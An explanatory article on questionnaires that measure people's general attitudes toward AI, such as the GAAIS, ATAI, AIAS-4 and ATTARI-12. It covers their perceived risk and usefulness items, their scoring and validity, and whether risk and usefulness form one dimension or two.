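# Measuring perceived risk and usefulness of AI with general-attitude scales

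## What are perceived risk, usefulness and appreciation of AI, and how does a scale measure them?

General-attitude scales for artificial intelligence (AI) are questionnaires that researchers use to estimate what a person thinks of AI as a whole. Respondents read short statements, such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous", and mark how much they agree with each one. The researcher then averages the answers into one or more scores. In *The measurement of attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, Schepman and Rodway (2024) give two reasons for wanting such scores. The first is that people differ in their views of AI, and those differences may be related to other traits or circumstances. The second is that opinions change and so need to be tracked.

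In psychology, an attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. A general attitude toward AI is an evaluation of AI as a class of technology, rather than of one system or use. For example, a translator may detest machine translation but still view AI favourably overall.

No respondent has encountered every kind of AI, so each answers with something more specific in mind, called the referent. It may be a chatbot for one person and a humanoid robot from a film for another. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a British study in which about half the respondents could give a plausible definition of AI and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. Researchers can narrow the range of referents by printing a definition above the questions. In *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial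 Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway told respondents that AI meant devices able to perform tasks that usually require human intelligence, and that these might be computers, robots or other hardware. Read strictly, this definition is still broad enough to include a chess computer from the 1980s.

Perceived risk is how much harm or danger a person expects from AI, and the statement that AI is dangerous measures it directly. Perceived usefulness is how much benefit a person expects from AI, either personally or for society, as in the statement "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence". *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, lists lost jobs, breaches of privacy and algorithmic bias among the risks, and convenience, efficiency and lower costs among the benefits. Appreciation is liking or admiration for AI, as in the statement "I am impressed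 by what Artificial Intelligence can do". It is a feeling, whereas perceived risk and usefulness are expectations about consequences, so someone may admire a program that plays Go without expecting harm or benefit from it. Schepman and Rodway nonetheless count admiration and usefulness toward the same positive score.

Appreciation in this sense is separate from "algorithm appreciation", a term from research on how people take advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) use it for the tendency to follow advice more closely when it seems to come from an algorithm than when it seems to come from a person. Participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* did this when they made numerical estimates about an image and when they forecast the popularity of songs. The tendency weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on the advice less than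 lay people did. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly in simple choices between a human and an algorithm. These findings all concern how people act in a task, and someone may follow an algorithm's forecast of a song's popularity and still find AI sinister.

### The roots in office software and nuclear power

Perceived usefulness comes from research on office computing. Davis (1985), in *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, wanted to predict whether employees would use a new program before their company committed to installing it. In the Technology Acceptance Model, a program's features shape two of a prospective user's beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far the person believes the program would improve their work performance. Perceived ease of use is how far the person expects to use it without physical or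 mental effort. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, because employees who spend less effort operating the program get more work done. Both beliefs shape the person's attitude toward using the program, which determines actual use.

*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) presents two six-item scales, one for perceived usefulness and one for perceived ease of use, based on studies with 152 users and four programs. *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023) reports that the technology acceptance model explains around 40% of the variance in acceptance on average, and that usefulness is the strongest predictor of intention to use a system.

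AI scales keep Davis's term, usefulness, but widen its scope from one program in one person's job to a whole class of technology and its benefits for everyone. Schepman and Rodway did not simply reuse an acceptance scale because Davis confined his model to systems that people use "at their own discretion". With AI, a company or a government often makes the choice and other people have to deal with the result, as when an employer uses software to sort job applications. This argument was stronger in May 2019, when Schepman and Rodway collected their data, than it is now that people open chatbots of their own accord, but it still holds for hiring or bail decisions. *Beyond Risk Reduction* also points out that researchers developed acceptance models for conventional software and did not design them to deal with uncertainty, opacity or potential harm.

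Perceived risk has its own research tradition. In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to answer "How safe is safe enough?" from historical data, assuming that society had already found, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance of risk and benefit. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein recount in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, doubts about that assumption led researchers to ask people directly. In 1978 the three of them and two colleagues had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. This approach became the psychometric paradigm. People rate the riskiness of many hazards and the qualities of each, such as whether exposure is voluntary and how much dread it evokes. Researchers then work out which qualities are associated with high perceived risk.

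Lay people and experts meant different things by "risk". Experts' ratings followed the number of deaths a hazard causes each year. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk ratings also reflected the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, which caused no immediate deaths but shook the entire industry. A high perceived-risk score for AI may therefore reflect a broader understanding of "risk" than a safety engineer's, rather than an overestimate of the number of accidents.

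Brauner and colleagues applied the paradigm to AI with 1,100 people in Germany. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do or cause in the next decade, and rated personal risk, benefit and overall value separately on six-point scales. Across the statements, perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variance in overall value, with benefit weighing somewhat more (0.71, against −0.50 for risk). This high figure describes averages over many raters, in which individual differences largely cancel out, so it is not a measure of how well one person's perceived risk predicts that person's rating of overall value. General-attitude scales instead keep the object being rated fixed and measure differences between people.

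### From answers to a score

These scales usually consist of Likert items. A Likert item is a statement with an ordered row of possible answers, often five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researcher codes 1 to 5. Many scales mix statements in AI's favour with statements against it, partly because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Before combining the two kinds, the researcher has to reverse-score the unfavourable ones. On a five-point item the new value is 6 minus the old, so a person who strongly agrees that AI is dangerous receives a 1 instead of a 5. Schepman and Rodway reverse the items in their negative subscale (a group of items with its own score), so a high score on it means few worries, which careless readers can miss.

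Reverse-scored items can also fail to measure what the scale intends. *Beyond Risk Reduction* used a short trust scale with two items for competence, one stating that automated systems are competent and a reverse-scored one expressing wariness. The two correlated at only 0.13, and the researchers dropped the wariness item. Noise from the reversed wording may explain the low correlation, but a person can also be wary of a machine because they think it is competent.

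Several questions do better than one because every answer contains some accident. The simplest model of an answer is

observed answer = attitude + error,

where the error covers whatever moves the answer apart from the attitude: a misread word, say, or a slip of the finger. If the errors on different items are independent, they partly cancel in the average, while the attitude, which all the items share, does not. Suppose that attitude and error each contribute a variance of 1 to people's answers. Half the variance in a single item then reflects the attitude, and any two items correlate at 0.5. Averaging four items leaves the attitude's variance at 1 and cuts the error's to 0.25. The attitude now accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the score.

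Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of how consistently items vary together, follows the same reasoning. In its standardised form,

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of items and r their average correlation. Four items with r = 0.5 give 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2/2.5 = 0.80. Eight such items would give 0.89, so doubling the length of an already decent scale buys rather little.

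The gain matters because measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, as *Enhancing Predictive Power by Unamalgamating Multi-item Scales* sets out. If the true correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation is 0.6, a researcher will observe 0.3 when both measures have a reliability of 0.5, and 0.48 when both have a reliability of 0.8.

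*Beyond Risk Reduction* defends single items for narrow beliefs that every respondent understands in the same way, and Brauner and colleagues needed them to cover 71 statements. "AI in general" is a broader topic, and a set of items can cover more of it. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Indices*, a methods guide for social scientists, recommends multiple indicators for both accuracy and reliability.

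Averaging answers across items reduces error that differs from item to item, but not error that shifts every answer in the same direction. In *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, Maul (2013) describes a method effect as variance in scores that comes from the measuring procedure and not from the attribute of interest. The order of a study's parts can produce such an effect, for instance when participants read about an AI that did harm just before they rate AI in general.

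A high alpha also does not show that the items measure a single attitude. For example, a scale might have ten items on risk and ten on usefulness, with correlations of 0.4 between items in the same set and zero between items in different sets. The average correlation over all 190 pairs is then about 0.19, and alpha for the twenty items is 0.82, even though the score combines two unrelated attitudes.

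Factor analysis would show that the imaginary scale mixes risk and usefulness. It starts from the table of correlations among all the items and finds a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for them. Each item gets a loading on each factor, a number for how closely the two are related. The risk items would load on one factor and the usefulness items on another. Slovic and colleagues describe the same technique applied to the qualities of hazards. People who rated a hazard as voluntary also tended to rate it as controllable and well known, and the analysis reduced the long list of qualities to two main factors: how much dread a risk evokes and how well people understand it.

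### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attitude it is meant to measure. Researchers argue for it from several kinds of evidence because no single test can establish it.

Content validity is how well a scale's items cover the concept it measures. Schepman and Rodway searched earlier surveys and studies for people's hopes and worries about AI, such as better services, job losses and misuse of data, and wrote 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable statements. Slides by the psychologist William Revelle on the Personality Project site describe a trade-off between coverage and consistency. Asking nearly the same question several times raises alpha, a measure of consistency, but leaves most of the concept unmeasured. Structural validity is how closely the factors found in the data match those the designers intended. A scale with separate scores for risk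 and usefulness needs at least two factors.

A scale has convergent validity if its score correlates with measures of related things, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with measures of different things. Schepman and Rodway compared their scale with the Technology Readiness Index, an older questionnaire about technology in general. They expected attitudes toward AI to correlate more with its questions about technology in society than with those about the user's own experience. Positive attitudes toward AI correlated most with optimism about technology, at 0.58. But the correlation with personal innovativeness was not negligible, at 0.42, and it lost significance only when all four parts of the index were in the same regression. With 99 respondents, this is rather weak evidence that the scale clearly separates attitudes toward AI from users' own experience of technology.

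Predictive validity is how well a scale forecasts something beyond the questionnaire, usually behaviour. Davis's usefulness scale correlated at 0.63 with people's self-reported current use of a program and at 0.85 with their own predictions of future use. It would be unfair to hold a general attitude toward AI to that standard, because Davis asked about one act, using a particular program. In the thesis, Davis had already drawn on work by the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen that explains why asking about a specific act helps. They found that an attitude toward an object goes with the broad pattern of a person's behaviour toward it, but predicts a specific act much less well than an attitude toward that act does. For example, a dislike of AI may show in a year's purchases, complaints and votes, but be nearly useless for predicting whether the same person will open a translation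 app tomorrow.

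## Which scales are in use and what do they ask?

Most of the sample items so far come from the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS). Its designers published both the statements they kept and those they discarded, so readers can see how they turned a list of opinions about AI into a scale and what content was lost. Other researchers have since built scales that are shorter, give a single score or cover only threats.

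### From 32 statements to 20

Schepman and Rodway, two psychologists at the University of Chester, found mixed views of AI in every source they searched for themes. In one, 979 experts gave their opinions on whether AI would leave people better off. Another analysed hopes and fears in British people's accounts of AI, and a third tracked three decades of coverage in the *New York Times*. Schepman and Rodway wanted their 32 statements to be general, without reference to a particular application, setting or period. A few drafts broke this rule, such as "I would entrust my life savings to an artificially intelligent investment system".

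The researchers recruited 100 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They sought only people with jobs, because AI was likely to affect workers both at work and in their private lives. The questionnaires contained 11 attention checks, such as the statement that a chair is an animal, and the researchers removed one man who got all 11 wrong. The remaining 99 had an average age of 36, and ten described themselves as qualified computer scientists or IT specialists.

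Like the sources, the respondents saw both benefits and risks in AI. Of the 99 respondents, 86 agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 78 were impressed by what it can do, but 75 saw a threat to people's job security and 67 were concerned about AI applications mining their personal data. They were divided almost evenly on whether AI is dangerous, with 38 agreeing, 28 disagreeing and 33 neutral.

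Schepman and Rodway then shortened the list in two rounds. First, they reverse-scored the unfavourable statements and checked how each statement correlated with every other. They removed seven that barely correlated with several of the others, which left 25. They then ran a factor analysis on those 25, using parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis compares the factors in the real answers with those that appear by chance in random numbers, and it supported keeping two. They removed five more statements because four loaded below 0.4 and one loaded about equally on both factors.

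The final 20 statements divided as intended, with 12 favourable ones on one factor and 8 unfavourable ones on the other. Cronbach's alpha was 0.88 for the positive subscale and 0.83 for the negative one. The two factors accounted for 41.6% of the variance in the answers. The rest came from something specific to a single statement, or from error.

Of the twelve discarded statements, four were favourable and eight unfavourable, so the negative side lost half its content. The losses included the statements about job security and personal data, two of the most widely shared worries in the survey. A person can therefore appear relaxed about AI on the negative subscale and still be certain that it will put people out of work. This is a normal result of selecting items by their correlations, which favours statements that divide people in the same way as the other statements. If enthusiasts and sceptics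 both expect job losses, an item about job losses does little to distinguish them, however important the subject is to both.

Ninety-nine people is a small sample for a factor analysis of 25 items, because a few unusual respondents can determine whether an item is kept. Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, treats more than 200 as a fair number.

In a second study, *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2022) addressed part of this problem by giving the 20 items to 304 UK adults in 2021, without restricting the sample to workers. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor and then tests how well the data match. The match was good, with a comparative fit index of 0.987 (1 is best) and a root mean square error of approximation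 of 0.032 (0 is best). The alphas barely changed, at 0.88 and 0.82. The study confirmed that the 20 remaining items form two groups, but it could not restore any worry that had been dropped because of the first sample's answers.

The item "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" performed poorly, with a loading of 0.47 in the first study and only 0.31 in the second, just above the usual minimum of 0.3. Schepman and Rodway kept it because it covers whether people feel they can rely on AI. They also thought it might be useful to researchers who analyse single items after showing people "vignettes that describe AI fiascos", so they expected the scale to be used in studies of AI failures. In such a study, a story about an AI's error would probably affect answers to this item most directly, whether or not the respondent's wider attitude had changed.

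### When a high negative score means few worries

Each GAAIS subscale score is the average of its item scores, from 1 to 5. The negative items are reverse-scored, so a high score on the negative subscale means a more favourable view of AI. A person who strongly agrees that AI is dangerous, sinister and likely to take control of people scores close to 1 on it.

Higher scores on the negative subscale mean less worry about AI, although the subscale's name could suggest the opposite. The 99 workers averaged 2.93, so they were slightly more worried than neutral. Similarly, a correlation of −0.2 between age and the negative subscale would mean that older people worry more about AI. In 2022, Schepman and Rodway avoided this confusion by writing that agreeable and conscientious people had "forgiving attitudes" towards the negative aspects of AI.

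Other researchers have described the scoring in different ways. The *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* correctly explains that lower scores on the negative subscale reflect stronger concerns and distrust. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality traits*, a 2026 study from China, gives two incompatible accounts in a single paragraph. One is that higher values mean stronger endorsement of "positive or negative views", and the other is that higher scores on either subscale mean more favourable attitudes. Only the latter fits a subscale with reversed items.

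Some researchers add the two subscales together, although Schepman and Rodway advise against an overall score. *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses* (2026) sums all 20 items into a total between 20 and 100. Someone who answers "neutral" throughout gets 60, as does someone who agrees with all 12 favourable statements, agrees with four of the unfavourable ones and strongly agrees with the other four (48 + 8 + 4). The first person has no strong opinion, whereas the second expects both great benefits and serious harm. *Determinants of medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (2026) follows Schepman and Rodway's advice and analyses the subscales separately. Whether a single score can be justified depends on whether favourable and unfavourable views form one dimension or two, which researchers dispute.

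Researchers can prevent most misreadings by stating in every table whether higher scores are favourable, or by giving the reversed subscale a name such as "absence of concern".

### What brevity costs

Twenty items are a lot for a survey that is mainly about something else. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2026) cut their scale to ten items, the Short GAAIS-10, and kept separate positive and negative subscales. They chose the items using data from three earlier samples of about 300 people each, then tested the short version on a new, representative sample of 500 people in the UK, for a total of 1,406 people.

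Besides factor analysis and their own judgement of what the items meant, Schepman and Rodway used Rasch analysis. This method places people and items on the same line, people by how favourable they are and items by how hard they are to agree with. For a simple yes-or-no item,

probability of agreeing = e^(a − d) / (1 + e^(a − d)),

where a is the person's attitude and d the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. When the attitude is one unit higher than the difficulty, it is 73%. With five possible answers, a version of the model applies the same reasoning to each step from one answer to the next. "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence" is an easy item, since even many sceptics accept it, whereas wanting to use AI in one's own job is harder. An item fits the model badly if people's answers to it do not follow their overall attitude,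 for example if many enthusiasts reject it while sceptics accept it.

The new sample dates from 2024, which partly answers an objection Grassini raised the year before. Researchers developed the original GAAIS before chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely available, and the public debate about them may have changed what people think of when they read "AI". In the 2024 data, the ten items still form two groups. But all ten were written in 2019, so the short scale cannot measure anything that the longer one leaves out.

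The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale, or ATAI, is shorter still, with five items and two scores. Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues published it in German, Chinese and English in 2021. Respondents answer each item on a scale from 0 to 10. Two items measure acceptance, asking whether respondents trust AI and whether "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind". The other three measure fear, asking whether respondents fear AI, whether it will cause many job losses and whether "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind".

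Grassini objects that statements about the destruction of humankind are too extreme to capture a mixture of optimism and specific concerns, and that having three fear items but only two acceptance items tilts the scale towards the negative. The objection to extreme wording is stronger. Someone who worries about surveillance or errors in medical software may reject the idea that AI will destroy humankind, and so score as less fearful than they are. The uneven number of items matters less as long as researchers score acceptance and fear separately. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, add that having so few items makes the scores unreliable.

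*Can we assess attitudes toward AI with single items* gave two German-speaking samples, of 151 and 386 people, the ATAI, the GAAIS, and two single questions, one about positive attitudes and one about negative attitudes. The single questions had moderate to large correlations with both scales. They are useful in a poll with room for only two questions, but they don't show which hopes or fears lie behind an answer.

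Grassini's own AI Attitude Scale, the AIAS-4, has four items and one score. It shows particularly well how a search for consistency can remove part of what a scale was supposed to measure. (The abbreviation needs some care, because Stein and colleagues use AIAS for the AI Anxiety Scale, a different questionnaire with 21 items.) The draft had five statements, which respondents rated from 1, "not at all", to 10, "completely agree":

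1. AI will improve my life.
2. AI will improve my work.
3. I will use AI technology in the future.
4. AI technology is a threat to humans (reverse-scored).
5. AI technology is positive for humanity.

The first two come from perceived usefulness in Davis's Technology Acceptance Model, and the third from the intention to use a technology. Grassini based the fourth on research into perceived risk and the dangers of superintelligent AI, with job losses and loss of privacy among the possible harms.

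In a sample of 230 UK adults, correlations among the four favourable items ranged from 0.63 to 0.77, but the threat item correlated with them at only 0.15 to 0.34. The factor analysis put the threat item on a second factor with the item about humanity, but the alpha of that pair was 0.50. Grassini removed the threat item, which raised the alpha of the whole scale from 0.83 to 0.90. The remaining four items fitted a single factor well in a second sample of 300 US adults.

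The discarded item was the only risk item in the draft and also the only reverse-scored one, so it is hard to tell why it failed. Grassini suggests that respondents may have misunderstood it or that it measured fear and not a general attitude. People who see AI as useful may also often see it as a threat, in which case the low correlations reflected real opinions and not a flaw in the item. The reversed wording may also have affected the answers. A second risk item, worded in AI's favour, would have helped to separate these explanations.

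The final scale measures expected benefit and intended use. Grassini writes that it also captures potential risks, but it does so at most indirectly, when respondents weigh possible harms before deciding whether AI is positive for humanity. A low score may come from someone who thinks AI is dangerous or someone who thinks it is useless. This is a serious gap for a study of how people react to an AI's failure, because perceived risk could rise a good deal without any item measuring it directly.

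Krägeloh and three colleagues (2025) also criticise very brief scales for offering too small a range of scores. Many respondents may then get the lowest or highest possible score, which hides any differences between them. This objection is weaker for the AIAS-4, because its ten-point items allow 37 different totals, compared with 33 for the eight five-point items of the negative GAAIS subscale. Krägeloh and colleagues' complaint that four or five items cannot cover much detail is more convincing.

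### Other starting points

Stein and colleagues based the Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence questionnaire, or ATTARI-12, on a theory psychologists have long used, which divides an attitude into what people think about something, what they feel about it and how they are inclined to behave towards it. Each facet has four of the 12 items, two favourable and two unfavourable. Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI* page lists all the items. "AI will make this world a better place" belongs to the thinking facet, "I am afraid of AI" to the feeling facet and "I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI" to the behaviour facet.

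The researchers wrote 24 items and chose the 12 by discussion before collecting data, dropping statements that were ambiguous, too specific or too similar to others. The kind of statistical selection that removed job losses from the GAAIS therefore could not upset the balance between the facets. They recruited 601 people in the US through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 490 after excluding those who had hurried or failed an attention check. Alpha was 0.93, and no item performed badly enough to remove.

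Answers run from 1 to 5. The researcher reverses the six unfavourable items and averages all 12 into one score, so a high score means a favourable attitude. Stein and colleagues wanted a single score because they regard subscales such as those of the GAAIS as two poles of the same spectrum. (They call the GAAIS subscales "acceptance" and "fear", but those are the names of the ATAI subscales.) Researchers can also calculate a separate score for each facet. Krägeloh and colleagues object that the three facets do not show up as separate factors in the data, so the theory guides the choice of items more than it explains the answers.

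The Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale is based on the idea that AI in general is too vague an object for a question about danger. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) object to an earlier American measure of how afraid people were of four things, two involving robots and two involving AI. One item was just "Artificial intelligence", while another was robots replacing people in the workforce. A score that combines such different objects is hard to interpret.

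Kieslich and colleagues distinguish four things that an AI system can do: recognise patterns, predict, recommend and decide. Their scale measures how threatening people find each of these in a particular domain, which researchers can change to suit their study. They tested it with 891 people in Germany, covering loans, recruitment and medical treatment. In medicine, an AI may detect an illness, forecast its course, recommend a therapy or choose the treatment on its own. Respondents worried little about the first three but more about the fourth. They also saw medical AI in general as less threatening than AI that screens loan or job applicants.

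The scale measures perceived threat, defined as separate from fear. A loan applicant will probably not be afraid of the program that assesses the application, but may judge that it could harm them by refusing the loan. Fear may follow from that judgement, especially if the applicant sees no way of coping with a refusal. Perceived threat in this sense is close to perceived risk as a judgement about consequences, and the scale keeps emotion out of the score more strictly than the GAAIS does. However, it contains nothing on benefits, and it gives no direct estimate of a general attitude because every answer concerns a named function in a named domain.

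Krägeloh and colleagues developed the Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI) from 96 candidate statements. They adapted 44 of these from two questionnaires about robots by changing the references from robots to AI, partly with the help of ChatGPT. The other 52 were new and dealt with matters specific to AI. One candidate reads "I am worried that AI could lead to a loss of privacy for individuals", and another states that AI can contribute positively to art, music and writing. In January 2024, 604 US adults aged 18 to 89 rated all 96 statements.

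Krägeloh and colleagues first treated the whole pool as one dimension. They reversed the scoring of the 54 unfavourable statements and repeatedly removed whichever statements in the pool fitted the Rasch model worst. After 82 removals, 14 statements were left, all favourable. They suspected that the direction of the wording had produced this pattern, so they also looked for the best items among the favourable and unfavourable statements separately. They dropped one favourable statement because young people agreed with it more readily than older people with the same overall attitude. Another, about new forms of interaction between humans and machines, expressed neither a favourable nor an unfavourable attitude.

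The finished AIAI has eight positive and eight negative items, scored separately. Its designers wanted to measure attitudes rather than anxiety, and they fault the GAAIS for including "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence". Both AIAI scores correlated only weakly with respondents' depression, anxiety and stress. This is some evidence that the inventory does not measure anxiety, although a person may be calm in daily life and still feel anxious about AI.

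Unlike the other five-point scales, the AIAI has answer options that run from "not agree at all" through "moderately agree" to "completely agree", with no options for disagreement. A 3 therefore means moderate agreement on the AIAI but neutral on the GAAIS. Comparing averages from the two as if they had the same midpoint will understate how much AIAI respondents agree.

### What the items cover

The table puts each item under the heading that best fits its content, though some items could go under other headings. For example, it lists "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" as an emotion, but the item also expresses something like admiration.

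| Scale | Risk | Usefulness | Appreciation | Emotion | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS (20 items) | 6, including danger, errors and spying | 7, including economic opportunities and wellbeing | 1: being impressed | 3: excitement, discomfort, finding AI sinister | 3: at work, in daily life, in routine transactions |
| ATAI (5 items) | 2: job losses, destruction of humankind | 1: benefit to humankind | None | 1: fear | None |
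| AIAS-4 (4 items) | None | 3: for one's life, one's work and humanity | None | None | 1: future use |
| ATTARI-12 (12 items) | 2, both weighing harm against benefit | 2: a better world, solutions to world problems | None | 4: two favourable, two unfavourable | 4: two for using AI, two for avoiding it |
| Threats of AI | All items, by function and domain | None | None | None | None |
| AIAI (16 items) | Within the negative subscale (8 items) | Within the positive subscale (8 items) | No separate score | No separate score | No separate score |

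The ATAI's fifth item, on trust, fits none of the columns. The Short GAAIS-10 has no separate row because its items come from the GAAIS.

The scales cover appreciation least. Among those with item-by-item counts in the table, only the GAAIS has an item directly about it, the statement about being impressed. The GAAIS draft had more, including "I love everything about Artificial Intelligence" and a statement that AI makes the respondent feel great about human ingenuity, but both were dropped. One item out of the 12 on the positive subscale is not enough for a separate appreciation score. A researcher who wants to know whether people can admire AI while expecting little benefit from it would need to write new questions.

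There are more items on risk, but they cover quite different things. The ATAI items cover job losses and the end of humanity, while the GAAIS items cover spying, errors, unethical organisations and loss of control. The ATTARI-12 items don't mention any particular harm. The two in the risk column are about whether AI has more disadvantages than advantages and whether it creates problems rather than solving them. Someone who expects great harm but even greater benefit should disagree with both, and would then score the same on them as someone who expects hardly any harm. The ATTARI-12 is therefore a poor choice for measuring perceived risk on its own, though it may work well for measuring an overall judgement of AI.

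Intention to use raises a different problem, because it can depend on a person's job as well as their attitude. The GAAIS counts "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job" towards a favourable attitude. Its first sample included a waitress and two cleaners, who might think highly of AI but see no place for it in their work, and would score lower as a result. The AIAS-4 item about work has the same weakness, and it has more effect there because it makes up a quarter of the score.

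Even scales with similar items may measure attitudes to different things, because respondents first read different descriptions of AI. The GAAIS opens with the broad definition described earlier, which includes robots. The introduction to the ATTARI-12 describes machines that sense, act, learn and adapt "in an autonomous, human-like way", which may lead respondents to think of more imposing systems than spam filters. Grassini's participants read about virtual assistants, recommendations on streaming services, grammar checkers and chatbots, so they began the questions about AI in general with familiar and mostly harmless products fresh in their minds.

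## Are risk and usefulness separate dimensions or two ends of one?

In the first GAAIS study, 86 of the 99 workers agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 75 agreed that it threatens people's job security, so at least 62 agreed with both statements. Psychologists call people ambivalent if they hold both favourable and unfavourable views of the same thing, and indifferent if they hold neither.

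Ambivalence can be widespread even if risk and usefulness are two ends of one dimension, running from hostile to enthusiastic. If it is easy to agree that AI is risky and easy to agree that it is useful, a person with a middling attitude will agree with both statements. The number of dimensions depends on whether people who expect more benefit than others also expect less harm. If they always do, there is one dimension, and scores on the favourable items and the reverse-scored unfavourable items would correlate at 1, apart from measurement error. If expected benefit does not help to predict expected harm, the correlation is 0. Most of the correlations that researchers have found lie in between.

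### Evidence for two dimensions

In the first GAAIS study, the positive and negative factors correlated at 0.59 after reverse scoring. Enthusiastic people tended to worry less, but the two factors shared only about a third of their variance (0.59² = 0.35). Schepman and Rodway then tested whether a general factor behind all 20 items was strong enough to justify an overall score, using two indices that equal 1 for a perfectly one-dimensional scale. Unidimensional congruence, which compares the items' loadings with those expected from a single factor, was 0.672, below the cut-off of 0.95. Explained common variance, the general factor's share of the variance that the items have in common, was 0.482, below the cut-off of 0.85. Based on these results, they advise against an overall score. In their later overview of AI attitude scales, they recommend two-dimensional scales as the best way to measure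 ambivalence.

The two sides are less closely related in the AIAI, where the positive subscale and the reverse-scored negative subscale correlated at only 0.29. Every pair of items within a subscale correlated at 0.45 or more, and every pair across subscales at 0.26 or less. Krägeloh and colleagues concluded that the subscales measure distinct attitudes.

Krägeloh and colleagues draw on the psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson's theory that favourable and unfavourable evaluations come from partly independent processes. One may rise as the other falls, or both may rise together, a pattern called co-activation. In the AIAI data, older people had somewhat lower positive scores and somewhat higher negative ones, which fits the first pattern. There was also evidence of co-activation, since people who reported more depression, anxiety or stress scored slightly higher on both subscales,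 with correlations between 0.12 and 0.29. The researchers suggest that distressed people may be more alert to both the promise and the dangers of AI, or that people with little distress may not have strong feelings about it either way.

Average positive scores on the AIAI rose from 20.5 among people with a high school education or less to 26.1 among those with a postgraduate degree, but negative scores did not differ by education. If the subscales were simply opposite ends of one attitude, anything related to one should also be related to the other. In their second GAAIS study, Schepman and Rodway found that people with more general trust viewed AI's benefits more positively, while agreeable and conscientious people were more forgiving of its drawbacks. But distrust of corporations was associated with more negative attitudes overall.

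### Evidence for one dimension

Stein and colleagues, who see acceptance and fear as two ends of one spectrum, tested several models on their American respondents' answers to the ATTARI-12. A single-factor model fitted poorly, and adding separate factors for what people think and feel about AI did not improve the fit. A model with a general factor and an extra factor for the six unfavourable items fitted well, with a comparative fit index of 0.98.

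The general factor accounted for 79% of the common variance and the extra factor for 21%. Stein and colleagues attribute the extra factor to item wording and call the scale "essentially unidimensional". They also report a hierarchical omega of 0.83, which means that 83% of the variance in total scores comes from the general factor, so the average of the 12 items mostly reflects something they all share. This is a good reason to use a single score for the ATTARI-12, whatever the cause of the extra factor.

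The ATTARI-12 result is a weaker argument for combining the subscales of other questionnaires. Several ATTARI-12 items ask for an overall verdict, so respondents weigh good against bad before they answer. The GAAIS asks about spying and economic opportunities in separate items, so respondents don't have to weigh one against the other. The two teams also apply different standards. The ATTARI-12's 79% is below the 85% cut-off that Schepman and Rodway used, although the percentages are only roughly comparable because the teams fitted different models.

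### How wording alone can create a second factor

Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, so they score high on the favourable items and, after reverse scoring, low on the unfavourable ones. People who tend to disagree show the opposite pattern. Both tendencies weaken the correlation between the subscales, and a factor analysis will then find two factors even if there is only one attitude. Careless respondents add to the problem when they miss that a statement is unfavourable.

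A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Let *a* be a person's attitude and *g* their tendency to agree, and suppose that the two are unrelated:

favourable score = a + g

reverse-scored unfavourable score = a − g

If *a* has a variance of 1 and *g* a variance of 0.25, each score has a variance of 1.25 and their covariance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The correlation is therefore 0.75/1.25 = 0.60, almost exactly what Schepman and Rodway found between the GAAIS factors. A tendency to agree that varies a quarter as much as the attitude would be enough to explain their result. The tendency would have to vary about half as much as the attitude to lower the correlation to the AIAI's 0.29. That much variation is possible, but needing it makes wording less convincing as the whole explanation.

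The good fit of Stein and colleagues' model does not settle the matter either. Their extra factor contains whatever the six unfavourable items share beyond the general factor, which could be a tendency to agree or a worry about AI that is partly independent of enthusiasm. Calling it a "wording factor" is therefore an interpretation. A model with two correlated attitudes is a special case of theirs, so theirs will always fit at least as well.

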